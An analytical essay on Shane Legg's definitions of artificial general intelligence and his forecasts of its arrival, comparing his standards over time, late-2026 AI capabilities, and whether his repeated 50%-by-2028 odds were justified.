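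This standard is very different from the 2007 formula, which allows excellent performance on one task to make up for failure at another. The specialist in the table fails the 2023 test as soon as someone gives it a card game to play.

The adversarial search is useful because developers can train a system on any fixed set of tasks, or on tasks very like them, and the score then overstates how general the system is. But the result depends on how hard people search and on what "typically" means. Legg has not said what share of adults must be able to do a task for it to count, such as 60% or 95%. The standard is also stricter than it sounds, because a determined team that spent months studying one ordinary person would almost certainly find something that most people can do and that person can't.

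### Levels of AGI

A month after the interview, Legg and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale in *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). It rates systems by performance and by whether they are narrow or general.

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example in 2023 | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
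| Competent | Median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| Expert | Top 10% of skilled adults | Image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| Virtuoso | Top 1% of skilled adults | AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | Protein-structure program AlphaFold | None |

Morris and colleagues thought "Competent AGI" came closest to what most people, including Legg, had meant by AGI. To qualify, a system must reach the Competent level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. They considered physical ability useful but not required, and noted that robots were lagging behind.

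In "Levels of AGI", Legg and his coauthors were less strict than he had been with Patel. They expected the pass mark on a suitable benchmark to be very high but "probably not 100%", because people are also inconsistent. But elsewhere in the paper they wrote that a system falls short of a level if testers can find tasks that people can typically do but it can't do adequately. These rules can conflict, because a system that passes 97% of the benchmark may fail ordinary tasks in the other 3%. The paper does not specify how many such failures a Competent AGI may have.

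The scale is also harder than it first appears because Morris and colleagues measured each skill against adults who have it. A system's French translations, for example, would have to match those of the median adult who can translate French. Most people cannot translate French, so a test of what people typically do would not include the task.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel later objected that the scale treats generality as all or nothing, and proposed five degrees of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the levels with making it harder to move the goalposts, since they don't rely on a single threshold, but notes that there is no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks. Those decisions remain with the company that wrote the scale, which also builds the systems being rated.

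### Minimal AGI, full AGI and superintelligence

Legg defined his current terms in an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), on Google DeepMind: The Podcast. Minimal AGI can do at least the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Full AGI can achieve everything human minds have achieved, including new theories in physics and great symphonies. Artificial superintelligence goes far beyond that, though Legg admitted every definition of it he had tried had significant problems.

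Legg set the minimum where he did because a machine that only met a lower bar would still fail at things we expect of people, while many people would fail to meet a much higher one, and we normally credit them with general intelligence. His test might contain thousands of tasks, and a system that fails any one of them doesn't meet the definition. A team also gets a month or more to look for weaknesses and may examine the inside of the system.

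Fry asked Legg whether he regretted coining the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). He said no, but that perhaps he should have defined it. He had suggested it as the name of a field of study, and people online soon began using it for a kind of machine and asking when it would arrive. He often finds that people who give different dates mean something else by AGI, and in some cases he agrees with them about what will happen.

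Legg's colleague Demis Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). This is much closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal AGI.

Two later papers that Legg co-wrote use different standards. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. It proposes giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then plotting where each system ranks among the adults on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues consider a score below the human median on any faculty a significant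 weakness, and they think a system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations.

Few people would meet that second condition. If the ten scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the real share would be much larger, but still well under half. By Legg's reasoning about where to set the threshold, the condition would be too strict a test for minimal AGI.

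*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) went back to a looser definition, under which AGI means matching the median human on "most" cognitive tasks. It equates this level with Competent AGI.

| Date | Standard | The machine has to match | Can strengths make up for gaps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Universal intelligence | Nobody; it gets a score | Yes |
| 2009 | "Roughly human level AGI" | Not stated | Not stated |
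| October 2023 | AGI, in the Patel interview | What people can typically do | No |
| November 2023 | Competent AGI | The median skilled adult on most tasks | No, but it may have a few gaps |
| December 2025 | Minimal AGI | What people can typically do | No |
| December 2025 | Full AGI | The whole range of human achievement | No |
| March 2026 | Above the median on all ten faculties | Adults with a secondary education | Only within a faculty |
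| June 2026 | AGI, in *From AGI to ASI* | The median human on most tasks | No, but it may have a few gaps |

### Is minimal AGI what Legg forecast in 2009?

Legg treats the human-level AI in his 2009 forecast and minimal AGI as the same event. When Patel asked about the old forecast, Legg answered with his current odds, and he now gives the same odds for minimal AGI. The word "roughly" in the 2009 post also suggests the ability of an ordinary person rather than Einstein's. Morris and colleagues traced the definition based on typical cognitive tasks to Legg's 2008 thesis, which predates the forecast, but Legg is one of those colleagues, so this is partly his own later account.

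The best reason to doubt it is that minimal AGI drops the requirement for physical movement. The AGI design in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* had perception, action and precisely timed movement. Two years later Legg required basic movement even of a proto-AGI, so he almost certainly thought full AGI would need it too. Dropping the requirement makes the target easier in the area where progress has been slowest.

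The newer target is harder in another respect. In 2011 Legg assumed that a human-level machine would be superhuman at some things and "sub human at others". Minimal AGI must at least match typical human performance at every ordinary cognitive task. Someone using his 2011 wording could argue that the uneven systems of 2026 are already roughly human-level overall.

The two differences have opposite effects, and minimal AGI is a fair stand-in for the 2009 event. It is also the only version with a test, which Legg published before anyone knew the outcome. Anyone who uses that test to judge the forecast should also report the result under a definition that requires a machine to move about and handle objects, because machines may well meet that definition years later.

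The choice of event has a limited effect on the score for Legg's whole probability curve. Suppose a lenient judge dates human-level AI to 2026, minimal AGI arrives in 2028 and full AGI arrives in 2033. The curve rebuilt from Legg's mode and mean gives those years about 7%, 6% and 3%. Even the last is three times the 1% a forecaster would have given each year by spreading the probability evenly over a century. But for the most quoted claim, the chance of AGI by the end of 2028, the choice can determine whether the event happens in time. In this example, it does on the first two readings and is five years late on the third.

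### What the systems of late 2026 can do

In mathematics, AI has gone far beyond what typical people can do. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, during ten days in November that also brought several other major results. People still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

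Progress in software is almost as striking. The evaluation organisation METR measures it by the length of the tasks a model can complete alone at a given success rate. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) explains that this length is the time a human expert would need, not the time the model takes. The best models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Genewein and colleagues list feats from 2026 that include translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, with draft repairs.

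The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to measure how much paid freelance work AI agents could do. Each agent is given the brief and files from a real project, and human judges compare its result with the one a professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%.

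These results are less relevant to minimal AGI than they look. Hardly anyone can prove the Riemann hypothesis, so a system could fail at it and still be a minimal AGI, and success doesn't show that the same system can do everything an ordinary person can. Mathematical discovery counts towards full AGI, which also requires the other things exceptional people have done. On the index, Fable 5.2 fell short of the professionals on 58.7% of the projects, but most adults would do worse in trades they have never learned, so those failures don't rule out minimal AGI.

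The evidence on the other side needs the same caution. In November 2026 Epoch AI graded six recent models by hand on tasks from its own research work. None of them met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 came closest, with an average of 82%, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Epoch AI's researchers are specialists, and a minimal AGI need not match them. But some of the models' failures had ordinary causes. The models settled for their first attempt, had trouble picking out the main findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. A team looking for gaps could turn each of these weaknesses into a task that needs no specialist training.

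Unfamiliar games are another good test of current systems. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new tasks, so what it already knows counts for little. Legg gave Fry a modest example of this ability, an AI that can learn a card game its user has just made up. Video games are harder when nobody explains the rules, because the player has to discover the aim. Most adults can do this in a simple new game by playing it for a few minutes. In late 2025, DeepMind's agent SIMA 2 could apply lessons from one game to another, but it worked from a person's instructions.

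Robots would clearly fail a test that included physical work. Google DeepMind's newest robot model, from November 2026, swept rubbish into a dustpan in only about half of its attempts. Legg's definition excludes such tasks, though his recent work is not quite consistent about this. Burnell and colleagues expect a generally intelligent system to be able to control a body or robot, while Morris and colleagues said that AGI does not need this ability.

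### The gaps Legg named in 2023

Legg told Patel that language models lacked several abilities people have, and that he saw no "big walls" in the way of adding them. One was deliberate reasoning, which developers largely added a year later with the first reasoning models. Three others were episodic memory, understanding streaming video and getting facts right reliably.

AI models have become much better at handling video. Robot models now act on what their cameras and microphones pick up, and since December 2024 ChatGPT users have been able to show it live video from a phone camera and talk about it. A year later, models were still weak at reasoning about a scene. Legg told Fry that they might misjudge which of two cars was bigger when one was farther away, or miscount the lines that meet at one point of a diagram. Almost anyone can do both. Developers may have fixed these errors since, but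 his test is meant to catch failures of this kind.

Episodic memory is the ability to remember something specific after a single experience, such as a name you heard yesterday. It lies between working memory and slow learning, both of which Legg thought language models already had. He expected that adding it would require a change in design, not just larger models. Chatbots have since gained a partial substitute by saving notes about earlier conversations and looking them up later. This lets them recall a name but not get better at a job.

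Legg told Fry that a fuller solution might store new information where the system could retrieve it, then gradually train it into the underlying model. In December 2025 he still listed learning over long periods among the main weaknesses, giving the example of a new employee who does not know everything on the first day but learns over time. Burnell and colleagues wrote three months later that many current systems learn only during training or from the text they are given. This is the most damaging gap Legg has named, because nearly every working adult has learned a job gradually.

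AI models differ widely in how often they guess when answering factual questions. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them difficult factual questions and measures how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, did this on 59% of the questions it failed to get right. The figure was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini's result shows that developers can largely prevent confident guessing. But Legg's test applies to one system at a time, so Gemini's result does not help Astra qualify. The figures include no human baseline, so it is unclear how Astra compares with people, who also guess.

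On this evidence, no current system is a minimal AGI. A team given months to find a failure would not need that long, since asking the system to learn a job over several weeks would probably expose one. Current systems come closer to meeting the looser standard in *From AGI to ASI*. That paper, which Legg wrote with thirteen others, said in June that models were already superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough", and the systems released since then have come closer. Someone who counts tasks and requires only a majority of them could reasonably say that the best models already qualify.

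Nobody can yet determine by measurement whether current systems qualify. Burnell and colleagues judged existing benchmarks not good enough, with large gaps in coverage of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and said they were working with academics on better ones. Legg's test therefore still lacked an adequate suite of tasks in March 2026, more than two years after he first described it.

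### The sceptics Legg predicted

Legg predicted in 2009 that when human-level AGI came, sceptics would deny it. By the autumn of 2023, people were already arguing over whether it had arrived. The AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig maintained that the best language models were AGI, but Morris and colleagues disagreed and rated the same models as Emerging. In September 2026, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman announced "the AGI era" after the release of GPT-6 Astra, and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*.

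This time Legg was among the sceptics. He called such announcements premature and doubted that GPT-6 Astra met even OpenAI's own definition, which requires an AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Results on the Remote Labor Index support his doubt, as Astra matched the professionals on about 21% of the index's projects, according to Anthropic's figures.

His refusal is also some evidence that he isn't bending the definition to suit his forecast. Had he accepted the claim, he could have said that AGI came within a year of 2025, the year he had thought most likely in his 2009 post. (He also works for a competitor of OpenAI, which had its own reasons not to concede.)

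The prediction about sceptics will probably come true. AI abilities are so uneven, and the definition of AGI so unsettled, that anyone who wants to deny AGI will be able to point to some failure for a long time. But such denials are only very weak evidence that AGI hasn't arrived, because sceptics would be likely to make them either way. Suppose some prominent sceptics would certainly deny a claim of AGI if it were false, and would be 95% likely to deny it if it were true. Someone who gave the claim a 50% chance of being right should then lower that to about 49% on hearing the denial.

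A defender of the forecast could misuse the prediction by treating every objection as confirmation of it, so that no critic could ever be right. By 2025, Legg expected something different. He told Fry that AI systems would probably become so capable in so many ways that people would call them AGI and argue about it less.

Sceptics have a better role under Legg's test, because they have the strongest motive to find an ordinary task that the machine can't do. If a sceptic names one, and other people confirm that the machine fails at it and most adults succeed, the machine is not a minimal AGI, whatever its makers have announced. If sceptics have full access to the system for months and still deny that it qualifies, but can't produce such a task, their agreement is no longer needed under the test.

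## What Legg has said since 2011

Legg presents his forecast as one he has never changed. In December 2025, Hannah Fry asked him on Google DeepMind: The Podcast whether he still gave AGI an even chance by 2028. He said yes, and added that anyone could see the forecast on his blog from 2009. His statements since 2011 mostly support that claim, apart from a slightly later date in 2022 and a clear change in November 2026. But repeating a date doesn't necessarily mean keeping the same forecast, because each year without AGI is some evidence that it will come later. A forecaster who repeats the same even-odds date for long enough must be relying on other evidence that it will come sooner.

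### 2012 to 2022

After his post of 31 December 2011, Legg said little in public about dates for a decade. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) wrote *General Purpose Learning Machines* in response to a question from the website Edge about machines that think. They said that machine learning was making rapid progress and was "set to make a whole lot more progress", which is equally consistent with AGI arriving in 2025 or 2060.

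In July 2022 the blog Astral Codex Ten quoted Legg as saying that "maybe we will have an AGI in a decade". He said this in an episode of DeepMind's podcast published on 15 February 2022, and a forum post of excerpts, *DeepMind* (2022), gives the full passage. The host, Hannah Fry, told listeners that Legg had been quietly making predictions for over 20 years. Legg then said he had always felt there was about a 50-50 chance of AGI "somewhere around 2030-ish", and that this still seemed reasonable. If the next ten years brought as much progress as the last ten, he saw "some chance" of AGI within a decade. If it took longer, he didn't know when it would arrive, but guessed "three decades or so".

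The original is much more cautious than the shortened quotation, which leaves out "some chance" and the thirty-year alternative. Legg had not "always" said 2030, since his published mean was 2028 and his most likely year was 2025, though "2030-ish" may only be a loose way of saying 2028. Thirty years from 2022 would be about 2052, which is close to the 90% date of 2050 he gave LessWrong in June 2011 and well beyond 2036, where his 2009 range ended. So in 2022 he seems to have had the wider of his two early forecasts in mind.

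His stated reason was the speed of recent progress. He recalled that AGI had been considered "lunatic fringe" ten or twelve years earlier, and that researchers, some of whom later applied for jobs at DeepMind, would roll their eyes and walk away.

### October 2023

In an interview Patel published on 26 October 2023, Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, for the reasons he had found in Kurzweil's book. He also gave a new assessment of progress, saying that developers could now train models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. He called this "the first unlocking step".

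He also expected people to misread the number. He joked that someone would tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong, even though he had only said 50%. The choice of 2029 indicates that "by 2028" includes the whole of 2028.

When Patel asked for the most likely reason if AGI had not arrived by then, Legg said he didn't know. He said all the problems he could see looked solvable with some years of research, but that research often runs into unexpected ones. This is a weak point in his reasoning, because a forecaster who counts only the known problems will tend to name too early a date, and Legg had no way to count the others. His 50% presumably makes some allowance for them, but he did not say how much.

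Legg described the years up to 2028 in modest terms. He expected models to become more factual, more up to date and able to handle images and video. The main result would be "loads of great applications", with some misuse. He did not predict the mathematical discoveries of 2026. Judged by that description alone, he would seem to have underestimated the progress to come.

That month Legg also discussed AGI with Chris Anderson, the head of TED, at the TEDAI conference. The published talk, *The transformative potential of AGI* (Legg and Anderson, 2023), has had more than 780,000 views and reached a much wider audience than his blog ever had.

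### December 2025

By his interview with Fry, published on 11 December 2025, Legg was giving separate dates for minimal and full AGI. He gave minimal AGI even odds by 2028. Earlier in the interview, he had said of minimal AGI that "it could be one year, it could be five years", and guessed about two. That would be the end of 2027, slightly before his even-odds date.

Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI and within a decade. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034, which is still within the range of 2018 to 2036 that he gave in 2009.

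His reasons had become more specific since 2023. He saw no fundamental blockers to fixing the weaknesses of current systems, and said that systems were measurably improving on several of them. In his view, some needed more data of a particular kind and others needed new algorithms. He added that there was "quite a long tail" of tasks on which AI still performed worse than humans. This is a reason for caution about the date, because his test for minimal AGI requires a system to pass every task.

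In 2009 Legg had used computing power to argue that AGI would come soon, but with Fry he used it to argue that AI would go far beyond human intelligence. He compared a brain with a data centre in power, size, signalling frequency and signal speed, and put the data centre six to eight orders of magnitude ahead on each. He concluded that human intelligence was "absolutely not" the upper limit. These ratios are a good reason to doubt that the brain is the best possible thinking machine, but they don't indicate when anyone will build a better one.

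Legg sounded more certain when he described his talk to the heads of leading British universities. He had told them that AGI was not far away and that "in 10 years, we're going to have it", and had urged every department to consider what AGI would mean for its subject. He was trying to get academics to prepare, which may explain why he left out the probabilities.

### The statements of 2026

Early in 2026 Legg posted that AGI was "on the horizon". According to Mordi, he said when pressed that he meant a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. He was also looking for a senior economist to lead research on the economy after AGI. The hiring suggests he took his forecast seriously, although a company the size of Google could justify one economist even if it thought AGI was fairly unlikely to arrive soon.

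In a mid-September interview with the *Financial Times*, Legg still put the odds of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%, according to both 凤凰网科技 and TVBS's *DeepMind共同創辦人警告AI發展不能超越安全 籲審慎看待AGI*. He described progress as very fast and said it must not outrun safety. He also thought a proposal by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, to slow the release of the most advanced models was "worth considering". Such a slowdown could delay AGI, but neither report mentions Legg making his odds conditional on there not being one.

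The interview coincided with the launch of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays about AGI. Legg and his two co-directors wrote in the opening essay that current systems still failed at some basic tasks, but that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon" (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Those gaps are the main thing separating current systems from minimal AGI, so anyone who expects them to close soon should probably put the odds of minimal AGI by the end of 2028 somewhat above even, unless "soon" means more than two years. The sentence had three authors, so it may not reflect exactly what Legg thought.

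Ten weeks later, on 25 November 2026, Legg raised his odds. He wrote on X that minimal AGI before 2028 was over 50% likely, and then put the figure at 65%. He gave no measurements to support the increase.

| Date | Where | What Legg said | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | DeepMind podcast | About 50% around "2030-ish"; otherwise perhaps three decades | AGI |
| October 2023 | Interview with Patel | 50% by 2028 | AGI, meaning what people can typically do |
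| December 2025 | Interview with Fry | 50% by 2028 | Minimal AGI |
| December 2025 | Interview with Fry | Three to six years after minimal AGI | Full AGI |
| Early 2026 | Posts online | 50% by 2028 | Minimal AGI |
| September 2026 | *Financial Times* | 50% by 2028 | Minimal AGI |
| 25 November 2026 | X | Over 50%, then 65%, before 2028 | Minimal AGI |

The last change is larger than the step from 50% to 65% suggests, because "before 2028" excludes the whole of 2028. In September, Legg's 50% covered the little over 27 months left until the end of 2028, which works out to about 2.5% a month if the chance is the same every month. In late November, his 65% covered just over 13 months, until the start of 2028, which works out to about 7.6% a month, three times as high. If the monthly chance stayed at 7.6% throughout 2028, his forecast would imply about an 87% chance of minimal AGI by the end of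 that year.

The monthly chance need not be constant, and Legg may not have chosen the word "before" carefully. If he meant "before 2028" all along, the increase was only from 50% to 65%. His joke about 2029 suggests he didn't, but he made it three years earlier.

### What waiting alone should have done to the odds

The curve rebuilt from Legg's mode of 2025 and mean of 2028 can be used to calculate what he should have said if he had learned only one thing since 2009, that AGI had not yet arrived. Let F(t) be the chance the curve originally gave to arrival by date t. If AGI has not arrived by now, the chance that it will arrive by a later date T is:

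(F(T) − F(now)) / (1 − F(now))

The numerator is the curve's probability of arrival between now and T. The denominator is the probability left once past years are ruled out. In December 2025, for example, the curve's probability of arrival by the end of 2028 was 62.9%, but 43.1 points of that were for dates that had already passed. Dividing the remaining 19.8 by 56.9 (100 minus 43.1) gives 35%.

The table also gives results for the wider curve fitted to his June 2011 answers of 2018, 2028 and 2050.

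| Date | By end of 2028, rebuilt curve | By end of 2028, wider curve | Before 2028, rebuilt curve | Before 2028, wider curve | Legg's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 63% | 53% | 57% | 50% | 50% by 2028 (June 2011) |
| February 2022 | 55% | 37% | 48% | 32% | 50% around 2030 |
| October 2023 | 49% | 30% | 40% | 25% | 50% by 2028 |
| December 2025 | 35% | 19% | 24% | 13% | 50% by 2028 |
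| September 2026 | 28% | 15% | 16% | 9% | 50% by 2028 |
| November 2026 | 26% | 14% | 14% | 7% | 65% before 2028 |

When Legg told Patel 50% in October 2023, he gave almost exactly the figure implied by the rebuilt curve of his old forecast. The curve had started at a 63% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2028, and had fallen to 49% after nearly fourteen years without it. He had in effect become less confident than in 2009, though he and most of his listeners took the number as unchanged.

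The later answers do need explaining, because Legg's date stayed at 2028. A forecaster who learned only that AGI had not arrived would have had to keep moving the even-odds date, from December 2026 in the original forecast to early 2029 by October 2023, to the late summer of 2030 by December 2025, and to about the middle of 2031 by November 2026.

By October 2023, the wider curve implies only 30%, so Legg would already have needed other evidence to say 50%. That curve comes from the June 2011 interview, which the claim that he has "always" given 50% by 2028 also depends on. His February 2022 remark falls between the two curves. Updated to that month, the rebuilt curve reaches even odds in the spring of 2028 and the wider one in 2032.

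### Why the date stayed the same

Good news about AI could have offset the effect of waiting. The amount needed can be expressed in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In December 2025, Legg needed evidence that moved the odds from 35:65 to even, which means evidence about 1.9 times as likely to appear if AGI is coming by the end of 2028 as if it isn't. By September 2026, the required factor was 2.6. For a 65% chance of AGI before 2028, it was about 11. On the wider curve, the three factors are roughly 4, 6 and 23.

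A factor of two is small, but progress that Legg expected can't provide it, because his curve already assumed that progress. He had guessed that researchers would have a substitute for the cortex by the end of 2019, so the transformer's arrival roughly on schedule was no reason to raise the odds. To raise them, the news had to be better than one would expect from his forecast, given that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025.

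The proto-AGI Legg expected by the end of 2019 came two to four years late, and a delay like that should push a forecaster's later dates back too. But much of the evidence favoured his forecast. By 2026 the largest AI data centre had thirty times the computing power he had expected before 2030, if low-precision arithmetic counts. The best models had also improved more than twice as fast since September 2024 as they had before. In March 2025 Todd argued that four sources of progress would all continue through 2028: larger training runs on text, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning before answering, and software that lets models act as agents. All four were still contributing in October 2026, and AI had progressed faster than most forecasters expected.

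Demis Hassabis, who has seen much of the same research as Legg, also changed his forecast. In March 2022 he said he would not be very surprised by AGI "in the next decade or two", or 2032 to 2042. By August 2026 he expected it in two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). The news that brought his forecast forward by several years could reasonably have kept Legg's from slipping later. But Hassabis works for the same company as Legg, so his forecast is not independent evidence. Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean something close to full AGI, so Legg is now more cautious than he is about when that will arrive.

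Justified updating is therefore a plausible explanation for the odds Legg gave in December 2025, but it explains less well why he kept giving exactly the same number. News about AI comes in bursts, while the passing of time lowers the odds steadily. It would be quite a coincidence if good news had offset the lost time at every point, so a forecaster who weighed both would probably have said 40% at some times and 60% at others. Legg said 50% in October 2023, a year before the first reasoning models, and 50% in September 2026, two years after them.

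Rounding accounts for part of this, since people say "50-50" for anything from about 40% to 60%. The rebuilt curve was at 35% in December 2025, so Legg needed very little extra evidence to reach that range. Attachment to a public number probably accounts for some of the rest. Fry introduced the forecast as "now quite famous" and praised Legg for his consistency, and Legg answered by citing his blog. A forecaster known for having been right early has a reason to keep repeating the original number, and may not notice that doing so requires more evidence every year.

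The increase to 65% counts against attachment as the whole explanation, since Legg gave up the figure he was known for. He also took a risk, because the new figure gives 1.3 times as much probability as his old 50% to minimal AGI arriving before 2028, but only 0.7 times as much to it not arriving by then. Still, he raised the odds without changing the year, and did so in public without explaining why. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the latest Remote Labor Index score both came in the weeks before his post and could have influenced him, but neither is much evidence about minimal AGI, and unstated evidence would have to be strong to support a factor of 11.

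A changed target is the least useful explanation. Legg made the goal easier in one respect by dropping the need for physical movement, which could have kept his odds up without any real progress. But he had already given Patel the same definition in October 2023, when the rebuilt curve could account for his odds without another explanation. His odds diverged from what the passage of time alone would imply after that, and the definition did not change in those years. The new target could matter more on the wider curve, where the gap had opened by 2023.

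Legg's position gives him an obvious interest in predicting that AGI will come soon. He is Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist and, according to *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026), the managing editor of its new institute. The DeepMind Institute introduces its work with the words "As we near AGI". Belief that AGI is close helps an AI company attract money and staff, and makes an institute devoted to AGI's consequences seem urgent. Legg may also overrate the research he sees every day and has spent his career promoting.

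Legg's job cannot explain where the forecast came from, however, because he published it in December 2009, eleven months before DeepMind was founded and more than four years before Google bought it. The abstract for his talk about the company, *From academia to industry*, describes him as leaving academia to found it with the aim of creating "artificial agents with general intelligence". His belief came before his financial interest and helps to explain it. At the time, an early date was more likely to harm his reputation than to help it. If his position has biased him, it has made him slower to abandon the date and perhaps quicker to raise the odds in 2026.

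The same position gives him information that outsiders lack. When Patel asked in 2023 how DeepMind was training its next models, Legg replied that he couldn't say much. He may have had good private reasons for 65%, but nobody outside the company can check them.

In Todd's scoring, the developments that AI company leaders predicted took up to three times as long as they expected. If the 13 months between Legg's post and the start of 2028 stretched by the same factor, minimal AGI would arrive by early 2030, close to the "2030-ish" he mentioned in 2022. The comparison is loose because Legg gave only a probability.
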